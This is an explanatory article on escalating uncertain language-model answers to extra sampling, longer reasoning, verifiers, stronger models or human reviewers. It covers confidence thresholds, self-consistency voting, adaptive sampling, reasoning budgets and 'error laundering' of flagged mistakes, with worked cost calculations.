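# Sending uncertain cases to more compute or stronger models instead of people

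## What does it mean to send an uncertain case to a machine instead of a person?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, answer almost any request, and some of their answers are wrong. An organisation that uses one to sort insurance claims or reply to customers rarely has the staff to check every answer, so it checks the doubtful ones. The obvious choice is to send these to a person, but the organisation can instead use more computation: the same model answers again several times or reasons for longer, a program tests the answer, or a bigger model takes over. Engineers call the computation used to answer a case, rather than to train the model, test-time compute.

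### The accept-or-flag loop

After a model answers, software computes a confidence signal, a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be right. If the number reaches a chosen threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it flags the case and passes it to a destination, which is something other than the process that produced the first answer. This step is called escalation. The idea is older than language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer.

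Two quantities describe how such a rule performs, and *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, contains the usual definitions. Write $\hat p_j$ for the confidence signal on case $j$, $\tau$ for the threshold and $N$ for the number of cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{j:\hat p_j\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{j:\hat p_j\ge\tau,\ \text{answer } j \text{ wrong}\}}{\#\{j:\hat p_j\ge\tau\}}.$$

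If a system handles 1,000 cases, accepts 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage, and also lowers risk if the signal is informative. The operator applies this rule from outside the model, whereas a model's own "I don't know" is a behaviour learned in training. A system can use both.

There are several ways to compute the uncertainty signal. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the ones that need no extra training.

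- Token probabilities: a model writes in small pieces of text, or tokens, and gives each a probability, which software can combine into a score for the whole answer at almost no extra cost.
- Stated confidence: the operator asks the model how sure it is and uses the reply.
- Agreement between samples: the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the share of answers that agree in meaning becomes the signal, at the price of several runs.
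- A trained predictor: a small separate classifier learns from past right and wrong answers to estimate the chance of success, in *No Answer Needed* (2025), from the model's internal activity before it has written any answer. That requires access to the internals, which many commercial models do not offer.

Where should the threshold sit? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it from two costs. Let a wrong action cost $c_w$ and a person's time on one case cost $c_\ell$. Accepting an answer that is right with probability $p$ costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average, and flagging it costs $c_\ell$ whatever happens. So the operator should flag whenever $(1-p)c_w > c_\ell$, which gives the threshold

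$$\tau^{*}=1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a wrong action costs 20 dollars and a review costs 5 dollars, the threshold is 75%. The formula assumes that the confidence signal matches the actual chance of being right. If the signal is always ten points too high, the system accepts cases with as little as a 65% chance of being right.

A signal is calibrated if answers it scores at 80% are right 80% of the time, but calibration alone is not enough. Lin and colleagues point out that a signal that gives every case the model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell cases apart. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

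### Where a flagged case can go

The five main destinations draw on money, time and human attention in different proportions.

- More samples. The model answers again, perhaps twenty times, and the system returns the most common answer (self-consistency, a form of voting). Twenty samples cost about twenty times as much as one, but they can run side by side, so the delay stays small. Nobody has to look at anything.
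- Longer reasoning. The model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. Cost and delay rise together, because each step waits for the one before.
- A verifier. Something accepts, rejects or scores candidate answers: a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model. The system pays for the candidates and for the checks. A person often has to write the tests or the specification beforehand, so human attention comes at the start and not case by case.
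- A stronger model. This is the cascade, a sequence of models from cheap to expensive in which each passes on what it is unsure of. Larger models are "significantly more expensive and slower", as Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Deferral to Learning*, put it, though the operator pays that price only on the flagged cases.
- A person. The operator pays wages, the case waits in a queue for minutes or days, and every case takes up somebody's attention.

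The machine options appeal to operators for several reasons. A review team can handle only a fixed number of cases a day, so a backlog grows when more arrive, whereas a data centre can take ten thousand flagged cases at three in the morning. Reviewers also get tired, and someone who has just approved two hundred correct answers in a row may not read the next one closely. On some tasks the model may already be more accurate than the reviewer, in which case review adds errors. These claims about reviewers need evidence, and they probably hold better for some tasks than others.

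The threshold formula above hides a problem with this reasoning, though. It treats the person as always right, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take the human's preference as the truth the model tries to match. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying such systems in companies, drops that assumption and gives human review a reliability of its own. A machine destination needs the same treatment. The theory of "learning to defer" supplies the rule: pass a case on when the first model's expected loss exceeds the destination's expected loss plus the price of asking. Nothing in it requires the destination to be human, and in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) the "expert" is simply a stronger model. If the destination charges $c_d$ and errs on this case with probability $e_d$, passing it on pays when

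$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_d + e_d\,c_w .$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and a mistake still costs 20 dollars. Accepting the answer costs 8 dollars on average, while sending it to a person who never errs costs 5. If a machine step costs 5 cents and gets 30% of such cases wrong, its average cost including mistakes is 6.05 dollars, so the person is the better choice even though the machine's fee is a hundredth of the person's. At an error rate of 20%, the machine's average cost is 4.05 dollars, which makes it the better choice. The break-even error rate is just under 25%. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on $e_d$, the machine's error rate on flagged cases. These are likely to be harder than average, so a general benchmark score can be badly misleading.

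### Five sources of error or doubt

A low confidence signal does not show why confidence is low. The classical theory distinguishes "aleatoric" uncertainty, which lies in the task itself, from "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from what the model lacks. Lin and colleagues note that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or a handover, and that a single number is not enough to choose between these responses. Even two categories are too few for deciding where to send a case. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, separate ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of sampling. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, include limited ability. Confident misconceptions are a fifth category.

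Random variation is the mildest cause of error, since the model can produce the right answer but may miss it on a single try. Taparia and colleagues report that Google's Gemma 3 model, when asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons, correctly answers John Astin if it always picks the most likely next word, but sometimes answers Ted Cassidy if some randomness is allowed.

Liu and colleagues attribute a failure to too little skill when the documents contain the answer and the model still gets it wrong. For example, a model may have the train fares, the railcard rules and the group discount in front of it and still work out the wrong price for a family of five. By contrast, a model with missing knowledge could use the fact if it had it. For example, it may quote a pharmacy's old Sunday hours because they changed after its training ended.

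Sometimes only the user has the missing information, as when someone asks for "a table for Friday" without saying for how many. In other cases, nothing seems to be missing. Taparia and colleagues found that Gemma 3 consistently answered *The Gangster* when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, while the answer key has *The Kentuckian*. The model may lack the fact, or the quiz-setter may mean something else by "first movie". Either way, the model's consistent answers give no sign of a problem.

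The sources overlap in practice, since an ambiguous question also tends to scatter the samples. Still, one can set out what each destination could remove in principle:

| Source | More samples | Longer reasoning | Verifier | Stronger model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Yes, if the right answer is the most common one | Sometimes | Yes, if some candidate is right | Often | Yes |
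| Too little skill | Rarely | Often | Only if some candidate is right | Often | If the person has the skill |
| Missing knowledge | No | No | Can reject a wrong answer, not supply the fact | If it has the fact | If the person knows it or looks it up |
| Something only the user knows | No | No | No | No | Only the user |
| Confident misconception | No | Seldom | If the check does not rest on the same belief | If it does not share the belief | If the person does not share it |

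The table omits retrieval (looking things up in documents) because it can be combined with any of the options listed. When the problem is missing knowledge, retrieval matters more than where the case is sent. A bigger model with the same out-of-date information will give the same out-of-date opening hours.

The row about the user deserves a closer look. A customer of an online shop writes "cancel my order", and her account shows two open orders, a coat and a kettle. Her message is the same whichever she means. Let $q$ be the probability that she means the coat, given the message and everything in the shop's records. Any procedure that works only from the message and the records is right with probability at most

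$$\max(q,\,1-q),$$

however many samples it draws and however large the model. If the records favour neither order, that is one half. A stronger model may spot a clue that a weaker one missed (the coat's delivery date has slipped twice, say) and so get closer to the ceiling, but it can't get over it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, has the same point in a phrase: even a "perfect model" cannot resolve the ambiguity.

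Extra computation can hide the problem. If the model habitually picks the most recent order, all twenty samples will say "coat", and agreement will be at its maximum even though the customer's wish is still unknown. A back-office reviewer would be no better placed, since he reads the same records. The customer can settle it with one message. The shop policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, requires the user to confirm the order number and the reason before a cancellation. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) goes further, using a simulated customer who reveals each private fact only when the agent asks for it specifically. Computation can still help the agent notice what information is missing and choose the right question.

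Confident misconceptions cause trouble at an earlier point. The literature has several overlapping names for them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes self-consistent errors, where every sample gives the same wrong answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls an error a confabulation if the model neither answers correctly nor admits doubt under any of the rephrasings or sampling settings tested. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can be wrong with high certainty even about something it knows.

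When a model is confidently wrong, the signal is high, so the system accepts the answer and usually doesn't send the case on. In the example of 1,000 cases, these errors are among the 40 wrong answers in the accepted pile, and no extra work on the other 200 cases will correct them. Catching them takes a signal from somewhere else, such as a second model's check of the answer or an occasional audit of accepted cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that as models get better at admitting doubt, most of the remaining errors will be confident ones.

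### Corrected errors and laundered ones

Sending flagged cases to a second machine step can correct some errors while removing the warning from others. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 120 are wrong, and flags 200, including 80 of the wrong ones. The operator sends all 200 to a machine step, which corrects 50 of the 80 wrong answers but makes 10 correct answers wrong. The system then releases all 200 without a flag. The total number of wrong answers falls from 120 to 80, and accuracy rises from 88% to 92%, but the number of wrong answers released without a warning doubles from 40 to 80.

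The 30 are cases of error laundering, which means turning a flagged wrong answer into an unmarked error by passing it through further machine steps. The 10 are ordinary new mistakes. The closest published idea is "confidence laundering", from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes systems in which one component passes its decision to the next as clean text or a command, so a near-tie between two options looks the same as a firm choice. Confidence laundering covers any loss of doubt at a handover, even when the decision is right. Error laundering is narrower, and one can count cases of it if the true answers are known.

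Sending an uncertain case to a machine doesn't have to hide the uncertainty. In the cascade that Wu and colleagues describe, the last model discards a question if its confidence is too low, so the customer gets no answer instead of a bad one. A system could also release the answer still flagged as uncertain, but that helps only if somebody acts on the flag.

Some laundering can be worth accepting. The machine step above gets 40 of 200 cases wrong, or 20%. If a mistake costs 20 dollars, the machine is the better buy, because a faultless reviewer is worth the extra cost only when the machine's error rate is above about 25%. If a mistake costs 50 dollars, that threshold drops to just under 10%, and the cases should go to the reviewer. The operator needs to know the machine's error rate to make this comparison, and can't get it from 200 unmarked answers.

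## When does asking the same model many times settle a doubtful case?

The easiest automated option to set up is sending the doubtful case back to the same model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several answers from the model and takes a vote. It needs no second model, extra training or human labels.

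### How the vote works

Self-consistency has three steps. The operator first prompts the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Software then samples several responses with some randomness, so that the reasoning differs from one to the next. Finally it throws the reasoning away, extracts the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and counts them:

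$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\ \#\{i : a_i=a\}.$$

The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half of all votes.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a word problem about how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM model always picks the most likely next word, it subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. Two sampled responses reach the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other first places the second stop at mile 45. The hope behind the method is that correct reasoning tends to reach one answer while mistakes lead to many different ones.

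On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain on such tasks came from the first five or ten samples. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its response did not help (74.1%). Voting also helped little where a model had almost no ability. UL2, a much smaller model, scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

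The answers also have to be comparable. Software can tally answers that are numbers or option letters, but two replies to a customer may mean the same thing in different words, so tallying them first requires a way to judge whether they agree.

### What the vote converges to

Suppose each sample is an independent draw, and the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$. Write $r$ for the right answer. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, define the difficulty of a question for the vote as

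$$d=\max_{a\neq r}p_a-p_r ,$$

the lead of the most popular wrong answer over the right one. If $d$ is negative, the vote is almost certain to be right once there are enough samples. If $d$ is positive, it is almost certain to be wrong. The reason is the law of large numbers: after $K$ samples the expected distance between the two vote counts is $K|d|$, while random fluctuations grow only like $\sqrt K$. More samples therefore return the model's most probable answer more and more reliably. Leaving exact ties aside, accuracy over a set of cases converges to the share of cases on which the right answer is the most probable one.

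Take two questions on which the model gives the right answer in 40% of samples. On the tempting-error question, a single wrong answer takes 50%, and the remaining 10% scatters over answers too rare to matter. On the scattered-error question, six wrong answers take 10% each. A single sample does equally well on both, but the vote does not:

| | Tempting-error question | Scattered-error question |
|---|---|---|
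| Chance of a right answer, 1 sample | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of a right vote, 40 samples | About 25% | About 99% |
| Chance of a right vote, 400 samples | About 2% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance of a right vote in the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Winner's share of the votes in the limit | 50% | 40% |

The last row matters most for anyone who uses agreement as a confidence signal. The wrong winner has a larger share of the votes than the right one, so a threshold at 45% agreement would accept the wrong answer and flag the right one.

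The table also shows how slowly a vote settles when two answers are close. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples it. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work by Huang and coauthors that establishes this relationship for voting. When the gap is small, a good verifier needs far fewer samples to choose among the candidates, and it can pick a right answer that is in the minority.

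### Why voting can hurt on flagged cases

Chen and colleagues gave an early account of how more samples can lower accuracy. They ran GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, including 500 claims from the fact-checking set AVERITEC, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Accuracy on AVERITEC rose and then fell as the number of samples went from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the right answer 67% of the time. On another, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time. Voting picks the most common answer, so with many samples it was reliably right on the first claim and wrong on the second.

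The rise and fall come from mixing the two kinds of claim. Consider questions with two possible answers. On a share $\alpha=0.6$ of them the model is right with probability $p_1=0.85$, and on the rest with probability $p_2=0.4$. One sample gives an accuracy of 67%. Five samples give 71%, because the vote quickly cleans up the occasional slips on the easy questions. After that the slow losses on the hard ones take over, and accuracy drifts down towards 60%. Chen and colleagues derive the best number of samples for such a mixture:

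$$K^*=2\,\frac{\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}} .$$

Here it comes to 5.2, which agrees with the direct calculation. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose most common answer to some questions is wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Bahuguna in which voting on hard questions did worse than a single sample.

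A large vote helps on a set of cases if it is more accurate than a single sample. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of cases on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer. A single sample's accuracy is the model's probability of giving the right answer, averaged over the cases.

Flagging changes both the single-sample accuracy and the share of cases where the right answer leads, meaning it is the model's most likely answer. Suppose an operator has 1,000 cases, a single sample is right 80% of the time, and the right answer leads on 850 of them. Voting on every case would raise accuracy to 85%. But a low confidence signal tends to pick out cases where the model's probability is spread over several answers, including many where a wrong one leads. Say the operator flags 200 cases, the right answer leads on 80 of them, and a single sample is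 right 45% of the time. Voting on the flagged cases lowers their accuracy from 45% to 40%, and all of the gain from voting on every case comes from the other 800, which the system would have accepted anyway.

If errors on the flagged cases scatter instead, as in the right-hand column of the table, voting helps most on those cases. A published gain on a whole benchmark can't show whether this is so, but the operator can find out by taking a few hundred flagged cases with known answers, drawing twenty samples for each and comparing the accuracy of the vote with that of the average sample.

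If the samples disagreed and the system passes on only the winning answer, users can't see the disagreement. When that answer is a tempting error, this is error laundering, because the wrong answer looks settled.

### Spending samples where the answers disagree

Forty samples are a waste on a question that the model answers the same way every time. Adaptive sampling saves most of them with a short loop:

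1. Draw one or a few samples.
2. Measure how far the answers disagree.
3. If they agree enough, stop and return the most common answer.
4. Otherwise draw more, until the answers agree enough or the budget runs out.

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, gave an early version called Adaptive-Consistency. After each sample, software takes the vote counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the two leading answers and computes the probability that the current leader is really the more probable of the two:

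$$P=\frac{\int_0^{1/2}x^{v_2}(1-x)^{v_1}\,dx}{\int_0^{1}x^{v_2}(1-x)^{v_1}\,dx}.$$

Sampling stops when $P$ exceeds 0.95. If the first three answers are identical, $P$ is 0.94 and sampling continues. A fourth matching answer raises it to 0.97, and sampling stops. Ten samples that split 8, 1 and 1 give 0.99, but a split of 4, 4 and 2 gives 0.5, so the question needs more samples.

Later methods differ mainly in what they measure and when. Some use the pattern of answers. For example, *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a rule by Li and coauthors that stops sampling once all the answers in a recent window agree. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that rules based on counts treat every sample as equally informative, so it also uses the model's confidence in each response.

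Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, go further and let confidence decide the winner as well as the stopping point. Each sample comes with a confidence $C_t$ between 0 and 1, for instance from token probabilities or from a separate scoring model. With $k$ candidate answers, the score of answer $a$ is

$$s_a=\prod_{t:\,a_t=a}C_t\ \prod_{t:\,a_t\neq a}\frac{1-C_t}{k-1},$$

and software rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Suppose two samples answer 12 with confidence 0.4 each and one answers 15 with confidence 0.9, with a third slot for answers not yet seen. The score of 12 is $0.4\times0.4\times0.05=0.008$, and that of 15 is $0.3\times0.3\times0.9=0.081$. After rescaling, 15 has 87% and wins with one vote against two. So the method can rescue a right answer in the minority. It can just as well overturn a right majority if the model is more confident in its mistakes.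 When no answer reaches the threshold before the budget runs out, the procedure still returns the leader, so an operator who wants a warning has to add one.

Checking each answer before requesting the next also takes longer, because the samples can't all run in parallel. Advance budget estimation sets the number of samples beforehand. Two methods do this by estimating the entropy of the answers, which is zero if all samples agree and grows as they spread out. *Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) approximates it with little compute from responses that are cut off early. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) trains a small predictor on the model's internal representation of the question. A question with low predicted entropy gets a single sample, while one with high predicted entropy gets up to the full budget.

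Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, sets a fixed limit on the total number of samples for a batch of questions. Each question first gets two samples. Questions whose samples agree get no more, and the others share the remaining samples. With four questions and a limit of sixteen samples, the first round uses eight. If the samples disagree on two questions, each of those gets four more. The method requires no extra model.

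Each row of the table compares a method with ordinary voting on the same questions. Results from different rows are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ.

| Method and setting | Samples per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues, maths tasks | 13.8 instead of 40 | 73.1% against 73.2% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 10.0 instead of 40 | 76.2% against 76.4% |
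| Aghazadeh and colleagues, five benchmarks | 6.7 instead of 16.0 | Within 0.4 points |
| Nguyen, small budget | 4 on average in both | 2.3 points higher on average |
| Nguyen, larger budget | 16 on average in both | No significant gain in any setting |

The 2023 rule, Adaptive-Consistency, still performs well against the new method. Nguyen compared the two on five open models, with Adaptive-Consistency tuned to use four samples per question on average. The new method had higher average accuracy on the three smaller models, and Adaptive-Consistency was ahead by 0.2 and 0.4 points on the two larger ones.

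### Saving samples and correcting answers

The first three rows of that table show savings at nearly equal accuracy, which helps a company with a large computing bill but doesn't correct the flagged cases that a full vote gets wrong. Most stopping rules aim to find the answer a very long vote would return, but sooner. *PETS* (2026), for example, divides samples among questions to raise their rate of agreement with an unlimited vote. Statisticians have also built rules that certify, at a chosen error rate, that an answer is the model's most probable one; *Adaptive Self-Consistency* lists two. On the tempting-error question, such a rule would correctly certify the model's most probable answer, but that answer would still be wrong.

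In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a rule that stopped sampling at consensus used an average of 19.8 samples per question, compared with 50 for the full vote. Both methods had an error rate of 60.3%.

Nguyen's method improves accuracy at four samples because it moves samples from questions that already have enough to questions whose answers could still change. On a set of competition maths problems with five difficulty levels, the smallest model received 3.3 samples per question at the second-easiest level, and accuracy rose from 65.9% to 69.3%. At the hardest level it received 4.8 samples, and accuracy rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Nguyen explains that on the hardest problems the right answer is often missing from the samples. Some of the extra samples also tipped the vote to a wrong answer.

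The rule also treats two matching answers as a sign that the question is solved, so a question that gets the same wrong answer twice gets no further samples. This is a sensible way to use a small sampling budget, but it leaves confident errors uncorrected, much as the accept-or-flag loop does.

### How well agreement predicts a right answer

This would matter less if strong agreement were good evidence of a right answer. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with agreement on GSM8K and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Ding tested the idea on harder questions, using 265,000 samples.

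The samples came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each worked on questions from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. They ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model) and drew 50 samples per question. Several participants ran each question, so Ding could see whether an error recurred under different prompts. For every question, Ding recorded the share of samples that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was right.

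Agreement among samples correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but weakly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, was between 0.20 and 0.59. It was higher on AIME, where two samples rarely give the same wrong number by chance.

The full GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most often, but this did not make its answers more accurate. If an operator accepted only the GPQA answers on which at least 80% of samples agreed, GPT-4.1 would have a coverage of 77% and a selective risk of 48%, meaning that 48% of the accepted answers would be wrong. For the mini model, the figures would be 62% and 36%. The overall figures imply that about 65% of GPT-4.1's remaining answers were also wrong, so low agreement did indicate worse answers, but high agreement did not justify accepting an answer.

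Several features of the study limit how well its results generalize. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody logged the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison in May 2026 with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions. The full model's answers were again more consistent than mini's, and both models were 48% accurate, but the difference in correlation was too small to be significant. A minority of the GPQA questions look ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. GPT-4.1, which the paper calls a frontier model, is well behind the best models of 2026, and the main study leaves out models trained to reason at length.

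Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on newer models, drawing ten samples per question from three of Anthropic's Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, and agreement predicted correctness much better, with a correlation of 0.74. The exact figures mean little with so few questions, but they show that the usefulness of agreement varies a great deal between models and doesn't simply improve with size. Ding also found that GPT and Claude gave some of the same wrong answers, which matters when pooling votes across different models.

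To study why wrong answers agree so strongly, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's data with a simple statistical model, in which each question has its own fixed odds for every answer and each sample is an independent draw. On GPQA, this model reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong votes. It reproduced essentially all of the agreement for five open models that Zhang and colleagues sampled themselves. Most wrong agreement therefore seems to arise as it does in the tempting-error question, where the odds favour one wrong answer and every further sample is drawn at the same odds. On AIME, the statistical model reproduced only 59% to 78% of the agreement for GPT-4.1. Letting the odds differ between participants' runs was more than enough to explain the rest, though we can't tell from the data whether the cause lies in GPT-4.1 or in how the participants collected the samples.

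If the odds of each answer are fixed by the question as the model sees it, changing the question's form may change them. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by shuffling the four options. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever its text. Some of the agreement over 50 samples therefore came from position bias. Another 50 samples with the options in the same order would have repeated that bias, whereas shuffling the options between samples would have spread those votes across answers and revealed the doubt.

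## Does letting the same model think longer settle a doubtful case?

Taking more votes from the same model doesn't change the chance that each vote is correct. A longer chain of reasoning can, because the model uses its earlier steps when it writes the next one. Suppose a problem asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. If the model subtracts the 20 miles but not the 15, a later step can catch the omission. Separate samples can't correct each other this way, because each is generated without access to the others. Longer reasoning can also make the answer worse, because later steps may build on an early mistake.

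Whether extra reasoning pays depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let $a$ be the share of cases the model gets right after short reasoning, $r$ the share of wrong answers that longer reasoning repairs, and $b$ the share of right answers it spoils. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,r ,$$

which beats $a$ only if $(1-a)\,r > a\,b$. Suppose $r$ is 30% and $b$ is 10%. On flagged cases with 45% accuracy, longer reasoning raises accuracy to 57%. On accepted cases with 95% accuracy, the same rates would lower it to 87%. The model probably spoils fewer answers on easy cases, but flagged cases still offer more to repair and less to lose.

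### How operators set the budget

The most direct way to control how long a model thinks is to set a fixed number of tokens. Researchers often use a method from *s1* (2025), in which software cuts the reasoning off at the limit. If the model ends its reasoning early, the software removes the end marker and adds the word "Wait".

Most commercial models now offer an effort setting instead of a fixed thinking budget. OpenAI's levels run from none to max and Claude's from low to max, according to *Exstill* (2026). Docker's developer guide, *Thinking / Reasoning*, lists none and max only for GPT-5.6 and later. Anthropic recommends using effort to control reasoning depth on models with "adaptive thinking", which decide how much to reason. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a developer requests a fixed thinking budget.

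Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance", so Claude may answer a simple factual question without reasoning. A question that only looks simple may therefore get very little reasoning. An operator who has flagged the answer can send the question back at a higher setting, but can't guarantee how long Claude will reason. Effort labels also aren't comparable between models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial at max, while GPT-5.2 used 7,611 at xhigh.

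### Where accuracy stops rising

Turning reasoning on can produce most of the gain from longer thinking. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a test on mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. The Claude models solved between 2 and 6 at every setting tested, so extra reasoning did not give them a skill they lacked. Higher settings can still be worthwhile. *Exstill* cites DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1-Flash, which show its average over eight reasoning benchmarks rising from 67.1% to 76.3% when the effort setting went from 25 to 100. The model used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens at the higher setting.

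Accuracy can peak and then fall as a model's fixed token budget grows. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested DeepSeek's R1-32B, an open model from 2025, on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy was 41.4% at 2,000 tokens, 55.6% at 10,000 and 53.1% at 16,000, where the model changed 2.84 right answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer it corrected. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models by asking for an answer at many points along the chain of reasoning. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked. Most late steps didn't change accuracy, but among those that did, losses became more common relative to gains. However, finding the peak requires the answer key.

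Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, argue that even the early gains are partly an illusion. They repeatedly added "Wait" to prolong the reasoning of three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of maths problems. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% when it used its normal 385 tokens, 87.3% with 1,100 and 70.3% with 15,980.

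Their explanation is that forced reasoning spreads the model's answers out. Picture answers as points on a line, let $d$ be the distance between the model's typical answer and the best one, and let $V$ be the variance of the model's answers plus that of a bell-shaped reward around the best answer. The expected reward is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt V}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2V}\right),$$

which is largest at $V=d^2$. If the typical answer is far off, some extra spread catches the right answer more often by luck, and further spread dilutes it. If the typical answer is already close, extra spread only hurts. The measured entropy of the answers did rise, from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. That fits the explanation, but the early gain could also have come from ordinary repairs. To an operator, 87.3% is better than 82.2% whatever the cause. The practical lesson is about price, since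 Ghosal and colleagues gained about 10 points over normal reasoning by spending some 16,000 tokens on separate chains and a vote.

The steep fall comes from forcing a small model to continue after it has tried to stop, which an effort setting doesn't do. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found losses without such forcing. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, in two ways. First, they requested different amounts of reasoning, from none up to 16,384 tokens on models that accept a number. Second, they drew five ordinary responses per question and ranked them by length.

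One task described an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. Opus 4 got almost every question right without reasoning, but long reasoning lowered its accuracy to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code. R1's accuracy on questions with five mathematical distractions fell from 70% for its shortest ordinary responses to 30% for its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier when it was asked for more reasoning.

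In a second task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it solved examples largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, the longest ordinary responses were less accurate than the shortest for all three models named above, but length may not have caused the errors, since a model may reason for longer after a bad start. Varying the requested reasoning budget is a better test of whether length causes errors. The results were mixed on the logic puzzles, but Opus 4 also did worse on the counting tasks with larger budgets.

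Gema and colleagues built most of these tasks to expose such failures, and the same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic sets. The results matter for flagged cases with a lot of irrelevant material, such as a question about one invoice with the customer's entire email history attached.

### Whether confidence still separates right from wrong

Accuracy alone is not enough for a system that may decline to answer. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) gave R1-32B and another open model, s1-32B, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. They forced the models to use thinking budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, in steps of 100. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the tokens of its final answer, and tested three rules: accept every answer, only those above 0.5, or only those above 0.95.

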